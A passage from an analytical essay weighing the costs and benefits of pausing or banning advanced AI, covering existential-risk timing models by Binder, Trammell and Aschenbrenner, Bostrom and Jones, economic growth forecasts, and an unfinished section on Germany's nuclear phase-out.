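Suppose the step risk shrinks by a constant fraction k of itself each year. Waiting is then worthwhile until the step risk has fallen to h/(h + k). If h is 0.1% a year, close to Ord's figure for everything except AI, and k is 10%, that threshold is about 1%. Starting from a step risk of 10%, reaching it takes about 23 years and raises the overall chance of success from 90% to nearly 97%. If k is only 1%, the world should stop waiting after about ten years, when the step risk is still 9%. Slow progress on safety is therefore a reason to build sooner, assuming that waiting has no other benefit.

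Under this rule, a pause can be well worthwhile, but a permanent ban never is if the hazard rate stays above some fixed minimum. A constant risk eventually ends in catastrophe, so after enough time almost any gamble is better than none. Binder considers only the chance of success, while Bostrom's 2026 timing model also includes how long people live in the meantime.

Governments may also stop waiting earlier than is good for humanity. A government that fears nuclear attack might put the chance of its own destruction at 1% a year. With k still at 10%, it would accept a step risk of about 9%. Binder points out that publishing a new safety technique can therefore increase existential risk. If the technique cuts the step risk from 12% to 8%, that government would go ahead, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

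Nobody knows the value of k, and a ban could change it. Researchers learn about AI safety partly by building and testing AI, so a ban that covered their experiments might bring k close to zero, in which case waiting would gain little. A pause that stopped the training of more capable systems but let safety research continue would be more likely to meet the rule's assumptions.

### Getting stuck at a dangerous level

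A permanent ban would look better if the risk from everything else kept falling. Ord gives an example in *The Precipice*. If humanity brought existential risk down to 1% a century and held it there, it could expect to last about 10,000 years. If it instead kept cutting the risk by a tenth each century, it would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

A world that had banned only AI would start with a risk of 8.7% per century, so it would have to improve much faster. It would need to cut the remaining risk by about 41% every century to keep its total future risk below 20%, or by about 87% to keep the total below 10%. Better vaccines, cleaner air in buildings and nuclear disarmament might achieve the 41% cut for a century or two, but people would have to keep finding improvements of that size.

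Another Oxford philosopher, William MacAskill, doubts that this can happen without continued technological progress. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that stagnation could leave humanity with the technology to destroy itself but not to protect itself. If that lasted long enough, extinction would become almost inevitable. If invention had stopped in the 1920s, for example, people would still be burning coal and oil, without reactors or cheap solar panels to replace them.

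Other research could continue under a ban on advanced AI, so the ban would not necessarily produce the stagnation that MacAskill fears, but it might contribute to it. Finding new ideas takes more and more researchers, and the number of researchers will stop growing if populations shrink. AI that could do research might be needed to keep progress going. How seriously to take the danger also depends on how far ahead one looks. A constant risk of 8.7% a century makes catastrophe certain eventually, but the average wait would be about 1,100 years.

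### Growth as a way to safety

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turn the case against stagnation into a mathematical model. In its simplest form, the hazard rate h depends only on the level of technology, A, which rises over time. Adding up the hazard over all future years gives the cumulative risk, X, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). The same total can be found by adding up over levels of technology instead of years:

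X = ∫ h(A) dt = ∫ h(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA.

Each level of technology adds its hazard rate, h, multiplied by the time spent there, to the cumulative hazard, X. If a level carries a risk of 0.1% a year, passing through it in ten years rather than twenty cuts its contribution from 2% to 1%. Faster progress may raise the risk in the near future by bringing dangerous inventions sooner, but it cannot raise the total. If technology never becomes safe, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. If technology stops advancing, h stays constant forever and X is again infinite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. People might be safer at first, but they would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were sent back enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

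This does not show that technology will ever become safe. For that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can give up consumption in return for safety. It chooses x, the share of potential consumption that people actually enjoy, so consumption is C = xA. The hazard rate becomes

h = c × A^α × x^β,

where c is a constant, α measures how much danger new technology adds, and β measures how much danger a sacrifice removes. They assume that β is greater than α. A society that held its consumption steady and spent all its further gains on safety could then reduce its risk.

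Richer societies buy more safety in this model because money becomes less valuable to them and survival becomes more valuable. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ), where γ measures how quickly people tire of having more. If γ is 1.5, then for someone with four times as much to spend, an extra pound is worth only an eighth as much. Raising x by 1% raises consumption by 1% and the hazard rate by β%, so a government that weighs the two correctly will choose x such that

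C^(1−γ) = β × h × v,

where v is the expected value of civilisation's future, with later years discounted. When γ is above 1, the left-hand side shrinks as people get richer. Meanwhile v rises towards a limit, so h has to fall. If γ is 1 or less, h either falls too slowly or stops falling, and catastrophe is certain even under the best policy. Economists' estimates of γ are mostly above 1.

A poor society gives up no consumption for safety, because consumption is still worth too much to it, and its risk rises with each new technology. Past a certain level of wealth, it starts to trade some consumption for safety, and risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have found one for pollution. In an illustrative simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard rate, the yearly risk of existential catastrophe, at 0.1% and growth in technology at 2% a year.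 Risk begins to fall about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving forever is about 65%. In the long run, the hazard rate falls by only 0.4% a year, and consumption grows by 0.8% a year instead of 2%, because people give up a growing share of their potential consumption for safety.

Faster growth lowers existential risk because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and because the prospect of a richer future makes governments more careful now. But a few years make little difference. In the simulation, a sudden leap of ten years in all technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, and halting all technology for ten years before resuming would lower it by about as much. Aschenbrenner (2020) had claimed, for an earlier version of the model, that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. Judging by the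 later figures, that claim is too strong for a ten-year stagnation. A pause on AI alone should lower the chance of survival by less than that, so it would be worth the delay if it made the eventual transition even two or three percentage points safer.

### Danger from progress itself

So far the model has covered only state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add step risk by letting the hazard rate also depend on the speed of progress, dA/dt, raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, two risky experiments are as dangerous together as one after the other, so speed doesn't affect the total risk, as in Jones's models of growth and AI. If ζ is above 1, running them together is more dangerous, so slower progress is safer unless governments respond strongly enough to offset the added danger. If all the danger comes from development, the safest course is to stop development completely.

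The real world has both kinds of risk. In that case, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a newer version of the paper, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) wrongly presented this as a refutation of the contemporary "obsession with technological pause". The conclusion is about the growth rate of technology as a whole, so someone could accept every equation and still want to leave out one especially dangerous invention while speeding up the rest.

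Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this themselves. They note that supporting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may do more good than changing the overall pace of technological development, and they say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technology. Banning a dangerous method of production is one way to lower x in their model, so prohibiting advanced AI might be the kind of safety measure that a rich society would choose.

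### If governments do not respond

The model's prediction that risk will fall depends on governments buying the right amount of safety, now or eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much this matters with an example in which the hazard rate is technology multiplied by a safety factor. The factor shrinks as 1/(1 + t)² whatever happens to technology, perhaps because institutions need time to learn. If technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative risk is 2, and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving forever. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance is zero. Faster growth leads to catastrophe in this example because safety improves too slowly to offset it.

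Carl Shulman raised a related objection in a 2019 online discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that this fear does not fade as they get richer. In his view, governments could already have both high consumption and very little existential risk if they could solve their conflicts and understood the risks, but otherwise more wealth will not help much and may pay for more weapons. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies large investments in AI safety and alignment research, and they argue that current efforts are far too small.

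Recent history partly supports Shulman. Covid killed more than 25 million people, yet Ord found that spending on defences against the next pandemic was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States, two of the richest countries. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear arms control, left the field around the time that nuclear tensions rose. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner can point out that nobody spent anything on preventing human extinction three centuries ago, and that by 2020 the world was spending about $100 million a year on it, by Ord's estimate. That figure leaves out a great deal of regulation and health spending that also helps. This fits the view that safety spending rises slowly as the world gets richer, but $100 million is tiny relative to the world economy, and such a slow rise would do little to protect against a technology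 that arrives within years.

The same objection weakens MacAskill's argument, though less. Stagnation remains dangerous even if governments are foolish, because their existing weapons will not go away. But if governments don't build defences when they can, progress may move the world from one dangerous level of technology to a more dangerous one. MacAskill's argument is therefore a good reason not to stop all technological development permanently, but it does little to justify building any particular invention.

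A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that today's risk may be low compared with the peak that advanced AI would bring, and that the case for speed fails if the peak is high enough. In the simplest model, a high peak changes nothing, because crossing it quickly still means less time in danger. But it matters a great deal if people could use the time before the peak to lower it, or if most of the danger comes from making the transition rather than from how long it takes, and both seem likely for AI.

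If humanity banned advanced AI and sped up progress elsewhere, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares want, it would avoid that peak and still pass quickly through the lower ones. Some of the defences that Ord finds most promising would not need AI, such as sequencing all the genetic material in waste water to detect unknown pathogens, and using ultraviolet light to kill germs in the air. It is much less certain that other defences could advance fast enough without AI, but at a risk of 8.7% a century, the world would have a few generations to work on them.

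## How many years of life would a ban cost people alive today?

Binder's rule for when to stop waiting depends only on whether humanity survives, so it gives no weight to someone who dies of cancer during the wait. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and advanced AI might have saved many of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) cites those deaths as a reason against delay. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to risk an operation.

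Bostrom's paper estimates which launch date would give people alive today the most expected years of good life. He limits it to a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever anyone chooses. He leaves for later work the impersonal view, which also counts lives that depend on the choice. He states that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists fourteen ways a pause could go wrong.

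### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he supposes that medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Let x be the probability of failure. Launching then raises life expectancy if

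(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This limit depends on the assumption that superintelligence would greatly extend people's lives. If it would add only 20 years, people could expect 60 more years after a success. The condition would then become (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%.

For the general condition, let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. A constant death rate of m gives a life expectancy of 1/m. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Never launching is then worth q₀/m₀, and launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁, so launching is better if

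x < 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀).

The limit for a 20-year gain rises from 33% to 67% if life after the launch is twice as good, and to 93% if it is ten times as good. So someone who doubts that AI will greatly extend life can still reach a high limit if they expect AI to make life much better.

A permanent ban corresponds to "never" in this comparison. If the risk of failure is 10%, the average living person would lose 1,220 expected years of life under a ban if success brings 1,400 years, but only 14 if success adds 20. If the risk is 50% and success adds 20 years, that person would gain ten expected years from the ban. The 97% risk is the point where average gains and losses cancel out in a model that ignores fairness, caution and the option of waiting. Bostrom does not present it as an acceptable risk.

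### Waiting for a safer launch

The next model adds that option. Suppose the risk of failure starts at x₀ and safety research reduces it steadily, so that it is x(t) after t years. A person's expected years of life, if the launch comes at time t, are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − x(t))/m₁.

The first term is the number of years the person can expect to live while waiting. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

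Take a ten-year delay when the risk is 30% and the death rate is 1 in 40 a year. Launching now gives 0.7 × 1,400 = 980 expected years. With the delay, a person lives 8.8 of the ten years on average and has a 78% chance of being alive at the end. For the two options to be equal, the later risk x must satisfy

8.8 + 0.779 × (1 − x) × 1,400 = 980,

so x is about 11%. The delay benefits existing people only if it cuts the risk from 30% to below that. If the aim were simply for humanity to survive, and the hazard rate from everything else were 0.1% a year, cutting the risk to 29% would be enough. And if the risk were 21% or less to begin with, a ten-year delay would cost existing people more than it gained them even if it made the launch perfectly safe.

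The best moment to launch in this model is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. This is almost the same as Binder's threshold, with a person's chance of dying in place of humanity's. If the risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's threshold is about 19%, whereas Binder's was about 1%.

The table shows how the best delay changes as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds further considerations, each row keeping those above it.

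| What the model takes into account | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 80%, falling 10% a year | Risk 80%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 14.3 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 75.8 years |
| Life twice as good after success | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 27.1 years |
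| Diminishing returns to extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 31.7 years |

The best delay is longer when safety research moves at a moderate pace than when it is very fast or very slow. Assume a starting risk of 50% and count only years of life. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If it falls by 90% a year, the best delay is 1.7 years, which is enough to make the launch fairly safe. If it falls by 1% a year, there is no reason to wait, because people would die faster than the launch became safer.

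Discounting means giving less weight to a year of life the further off it is. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years lived now, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk therefore falls from 97% to 44%. Bostrom says his adjustments don't change the basic result, and this is mostly true for the timing of a launch when safety improves quickly. But for someone deciding whether to support a permanent ban, a modest preference for the near future cuts the acceptable risk by more than half.

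Discounting can also favour a shorter delay, because an impatient person wants a better life to start soon. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life after success is twice as good as life today. If life after success is no better, the same change lengthens the best delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years.

The last row of the table accounts for most people valuing a tenth extra decade more than a hundredth. Bostrom values a life of n years at n^0.74, using estimates from health economics, so living 35 times as long is only about 14 times as good. Someone with these values would bet their life for twice as many years only if they had at least a 60% chance of winning. Nobody has lived for centuries, so the estimates may not apply to such long lives. Even with all these adjustments, a person who faces a 50%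 risk that falls by 10% a year should launch when the risk is still about 21%.

In these models, never launching is the best choice only if the risk is above the limit and research does nothing to reduce it. When Bostrom counts only years of life, never launching is best at a risk of 99% but not at 95%. It is already best at 50% with a 3% discount rate, and at 80% when he adds a better quality of life and diminishing returns. If research reduces the risk at all, the best launch date is finite but may be very distant. At a 3% discount rate, the best delay is 142 years for a 50% risk that falls by 0.1% a year and 612 years for an 80% risk, which for people alive today amounts to a permanent ban. Someone who, like Yudkowsky and Soares, puts the risk at 99%, and expects a 1% improvement each year, should wait about 35 years without discounting and 97 years with it.

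### Pausing late

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. If such a system existed now, the best pause before launching it would be 1.3 years at an initial risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80%.

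If the system would normally take five years to build and the risk is 20%, the best plan is to build it immediately and then wait 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On these assumptions, a ban on development would stop work when a year of research does less good than it would later.

He also adds safety tests, which riskier systems fail more often. The best plan is then to launch if the results are good and wait if they are bad. If the rates of progress are the same as before, the system is already built and its initial risk is unknown, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to just over 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%.

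Much of the advice to hurry depends on the assumed rates of progress. It also depends on developers being able to keep a finished system unused for a year or more. Aguirre's warning that people will want to use or steal something so expensive applies especially here, because the system would be ready and its owners would have rivals. Bostrom accepts that ideal timing may be impossible to achieve, and notes that only months separate the leading developers.

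### Who dies during a delay?

The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year because it gives the right average of 40 remaining years of life. But 62 million people die each year, which is only about 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion. In the model, 22% of the people now alive die within ten years, compared with about 8% at the present rate.

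This makes a large difference to the worked example. If 8% of people die during a ten-year delay, the delay only has to cut the risk from 30% to 25%, not to 11%, to be worthwhile for existing people. With a death rate of 1% a year, which allows for today's population growing older, the best wait for someone facing a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about eight and a half years, not eight months. Over very long delays, the model instead understates deaths. It implies that 8% of today's people would still be alive after a century, when hardly any would be.

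A 1% chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur in 16 months. If success would save everyone who is dying now, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. A smaller reduction is enough if success would save only some of them.

The interests of the young and the old also conflict, which averages don't show. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch people would die at the rate of healthy people in their early twenties, so people in that group already have that death rate. If they care only about how long they live, they lose nothing by waiting, and should wait while the launch is getting safer until age starts to raise their death rate. An 85-year-old cannot wait long. Bostrom recognises that old, ill, poor or unhappy people should generally want an earlier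 launch than young, comfortable people.

He argues that this favours speed if society gives priority to the worse off (prioritarianism). Poor countries have younger populations than rich ones, but their people still have fewer years left on average, so he does not expect this age difference to reverse the argument. He gives only the direction of the effect, not its size in years.

Giving priority to the worse off could also favour delay. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond it adds little. The young would then lose the most if a launch failed, and the old would gain little if it succeeded. Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects that old age seems to have little value mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over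 would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, though it does not show how much they would risk for another thousand years.

### Does the argument need such long lives?

When Bostrom posted the paper on an online forum, readers attacked many of its assumptions. One called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary. Raising it to a million years would make little difference, though the reader claimed that it would make an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the level of risk at which to launch would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%, because even with 1,400 years, almost everything a person stands to gain comes after the launch.

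A lower figure matters far more. If success adds only 20 years, the threshold under the same formula is 6.4%, and someone who faces a 20% risk should wait almost 11 years. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infections, and people might one day keep backup copies of their minds. That is fair if superintelligence can halt ageing, but he does not estimate the probability that it can. Doubt on this point weakens his argument less than one might expect. If success has a one in ten chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise adds 20, they would live an average of 194 years after a success, and the limit on acceptable risk in the choice between now and never would be 79%.

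In the model, everyone also benefits as soon as the launch succeeds. Bostrom does not expect AI just short of superintelligence to reduce death rates quickly, because new medicines need long trials and take years to reach most of the world. If similar delays followed a successful launch, launching sooner would save fewer people. Other readers feared that a superintelligence might keep people alive in servitude to whoever controlled it. The model leaves out any outcome worse than death, since it includes only a long life and immediate death.

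### Children and future generations

Even people who care mostly about the living usually want their families and humanity to continue. Bostrom expects concern for family to roughly cancel out, because a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might accept an earlier one for hers. But this covers only relatives who are already alive, not a young couple's wish to have children or anyone's wish that there should still be people in 500 years.

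In reply to readers, he said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views. He added that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. A critic responded that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

The critic has the stronger argument, because even a modest concern for the future changes the answer. Another reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, then by Bostrom's formula, people who think only of themselves should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. People willing to make that sacrifice could wait about 22 years, which would halve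 the risk to 16%.

### A gamble with everyone's life

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of an AI launch that might kill everyone. Häggström concedes that requiring everybody's agreement would amount to a complete prohibition, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects most people to reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He says that launching anyway, on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests, would be a kind of paternalism he cannot accept.

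He cites no survey, so this is a guess about public opinion, but his point about consent does not depend on it. When a reader raised a similar objection, Bostrom answered that the outcome will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so it is useful to know which way to push them. That explains why someone might want the calculation, but it does not justify imposing the gamble. A ban is also imposed on people who have not agreed to it, since a dying person who would gladly take the risk loses the chance, but unlike the gamble, it can be lifted if society changes its mind.

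Another reader pointed out that, in the simplest model, a 30% chance that everyone dies counts the same as killing 30% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, yet for anyone who cares about the future it is less bad than the first, because some people survive. Bostrom replied that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that it would leave victims and survivors extremely unequal. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on principles outside the model. Anyone who accepts them has to agree that expected years of life cannot settle how much risk is acceptable.

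Häggström also worries about how policymakers will use the paper. He regards its restriction to existing people as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions when challenged, while readers still come away with the case for speed. Bostrom has admitted that people may quote the paper in this way. The abstract and conclusion both state the restriction, but a busy minister is more likely to remember the comparison with surgery than the condition attached to it.

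### Medicine without superintelligence

Most of the results assume that death rates will stay the same until a launch, but Bostrom also calculates the best pause if they fall. Suppose a system capable of superintelligence already exists, the initial risk is 50%, and other medical advances have cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year. With a 3% discount rate, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years, and with a 1.5% rate it is almost 15 years. If the initial risk is 80% and the discount rate is 1.5%, it is nearly 34 years.

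Such advances can affect the decision before they arrive. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. If they then waited 50 years, they would face about five years at today's risk of death and 45 years at a tenth of it, which together equal less than ten years at today's risk. Most people alive could expect to live to see a launch 50 years away, and safety research might have made it far less dangerous by then.

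One critic complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely this medical progress is. Bostrom replied that research on ageing has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took this as another reason to pause late rather than early. He also thought there was a fair chance that existing methods of freezing the dead preserve them well enough for later revival, but noted that hardly anyone uses them.

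The omission matters more for a ban than for the short pauses Bostrom favours, because a ban gives other research decades to succeed or fail. Advocates of a ban could reduce the years of life lost by people alive today by funding research on ageing and keeping medical AI among the permitted safe technologies where they can. If the research failed, almost everyone now alive would die before a century-long ban ended, as they would have if nobody had thought of superintelligence.

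## What would a ban cost in income and health?

Most proposals for a ban would leave existing AI in place. Businesses are still working out how to use it, so much of the gain economists expect from AI would arrive anyway. The loss from a ban is whatever the prohibited systems would have added. That loss would be larger if the ban also covered systems people already have, as it would if regulators applied Aguirre's three properties to the models of 2026.

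### How much growth is at stake

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu gave one of the lowest forecasts of AI's effect on productivity. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would profitably take over within ten years, about 5%, by the average saving on each, about 14%. This gave a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade. He had in mind AI like that of 2024. Most bans would permit such AI, so they would sacrifice little of this small gain. His 5% estimate now looks low, because the best models of 2026 can work alone for many hours.

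At the other extreme, Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) considers growth of more than 30% a year. If AI could do research, a richer economy could build more AI researchers, whose ideas would make the economy richer still. Sceptics reply that factories take time to build and drugs take time to test, however clever the designers are.

The table shows what these forecasts imply, assuming that income would grow by 2% a year under a ban.

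| Growth per year with advanced AI | Income after 10 years, compared with a ban | Income after 30 years, compared with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 2.07% (close to Acemoglu's forecast) | 0.7% higher | 2% higher |
| 3% | 10% higher | 34% higher |
| 10% | 2.1 times as high | 9.6 times as high |
| 30% | 11 times as high | About 1,400 times as high |

Under a permanent ban, the income gap keeps widening. A ten-year pause costs much less. If growth is 2% during the pause instead of the 10% it would have been with AI, the world ends up about eight years behind where it would have been and stays that far behind.

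A ban would also cause some immediate losses. As of their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That is more than 2% of American GDP, and much of the money is for AI data centres. If a ban made many of those projects pointless, shareholders would lose money, builders would lose contracts, and a recession might follow. Not all of the $725 billion would be lost, though, because permitted AI needs data centres too, and the engineers and electricity that the cancelled projects would have used could eventually produce something else.

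### Jones's planner

Multiplying people's income by ten does not make them ten times as well off. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) builds this into a model of how much extinction risk a benevolent planner should accept for faster growth. Jones, a Stanford economist, notes that AI that could transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be dangerous. Someone who shares Acemoglu's modest expectations for AI should therefore think a ban would sacrifice very little, but may also think it unnecessary.

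In the simplest version, using AI raises consumption at a rate g and carries a hazard rate h. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−hT). If u(c) is the well-being that a person gets from a year of life, and being dead counts as zero, the planner chooses T to maximise

e^(−hT) × u(c).

Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

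h × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, or about $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Americans consume about $40,000 each per year, so v is about 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, using it for a year gains 10% of a year's consumption and loses 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of a year's, so the planner goes ahead. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and when v reaches 10 the planner should stop.

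How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. γ also determined whether risk would fall in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, then v equals 6 + ln c when γ is 1, and consumption has to rise about 55-fold for v to reach 10. When γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, and a 57% rise is enough.

| γ | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of using AI | Total risk of extinction |
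|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should stop when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, the planner should never start, whichever value of γ is right. When γ is 1, doubling the risk therefore reduces the recommended time using AI from 40 years to zero. Jones says that both risk figures are made up, and nobody can measure the difference between them.

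The model also suggests that poorer people should accept more risk for growth than richer people. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption, and should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. The average American should accept no more than about 1.7%. Rich countries could therefore agree on a ban that hurts poor countries most.

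### Longer lives change the answer

Jones also considers a single decision about whether to adopt AI, where adopting it carries a one-off risk that everyone dies. This is closer to the choice about a permanent ban. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The planner discounts the future by 1% a year, before allowing for deaths. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

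| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk when γ is 2 or more. With γ at 2, a year's well-being is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore raise well-being by only a sixth, and ordinary growth would eventually provide most of that gain anyway. Estimates of γ are usually above 1, which supports caution. Growiec and Prettner, who use the same kind of utility function, also find that its curvature matters a great deal, but they warn that few people have applied such functions to extinction.

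A lower death rate has a much larger effect than extra growth because it does not have diminishing returns. To an individual, a reduced chance of dying of cancer offsets an increased chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. With γ at 2, halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 26% even without extra growth.

That result depends on a very large medical advance. Like Bostrom, Jones assumes a death rate that does not change with age, so halving it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. But an adult's annual chance of dying doubles about every eight years, and halving it at every age would add only about eight years of life, so only AI that slowed ageing itself would justify the 29% limit. If AI brought 10% growth but lengthened lives by only a tenth, Jones's formula would give a limit of about 9%.

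Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the limit. Suppose the planner hardly discounts the future, AI makes consumption infinite and γ is 2. If death rates stay the same, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more future value. If AI halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91%. The model keeps the birth rate the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and most of the benefit comes from the additional people. Jones checks this by holding the number of births constant instead. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population, and a utilitarian should accept a risk of up to 50%.

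Both figures assume that nobody could ever halve the death rate without AI. That is a strong assumption even for a permanent ban, and a pause would only delay the gain in lifespan.

The planner in these models cannot wait for AI to become safer. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling before making the calculation. An online follow-up, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, allows for a pause. In August 2025, after correcting an error in the code, its author reported that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

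### What safety is worth

After asking how much risk people should accept for growth, Jones calculates how much income they should give up for safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). During the Covid pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in economic activity to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year.

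How much to spend in practice depends on how much the money can reduce the risk. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that he could not give the exact number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The same arithmetic shows how much risk a ban would have to avoid to justify its cost. Suppose a ban lowers annual US growth by one percentage point for 20 years. The yearly losses, each measured as a share of that year's income, add up to about two years' income. If avoiding each percentage point of risk is worth $100,000, the ban would have to avoid a risk of just under 2%. If AI would have raised incomes by only 0.7% per decade, the loss is about seven weeks' income, and the ban would have to avoid a risk of only about 0.1%.

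These figures suit small risks best, because economists estimate the value of a life from choices such as how much extra pay people want for slightly more dangerous work. The figures also depend on the ban preventing the catastrophe. If the ban only delays it, people give up just as much for a smaller benefit.

### Germany's reactors

Forecasts about AI are hard to check, but economists have measured what it cost to give up other technologies. In early 2011 Germany's 17 nuclear reactors supplied about a quarter of its electricity. An earlier government had planned to close them all by 2022, but Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the newest into the 2030s. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. About 250,000 Germans protested against nuclear power in the following weeks. Merkel's government suspended the extensions and took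 eight older reactors offline for testing.

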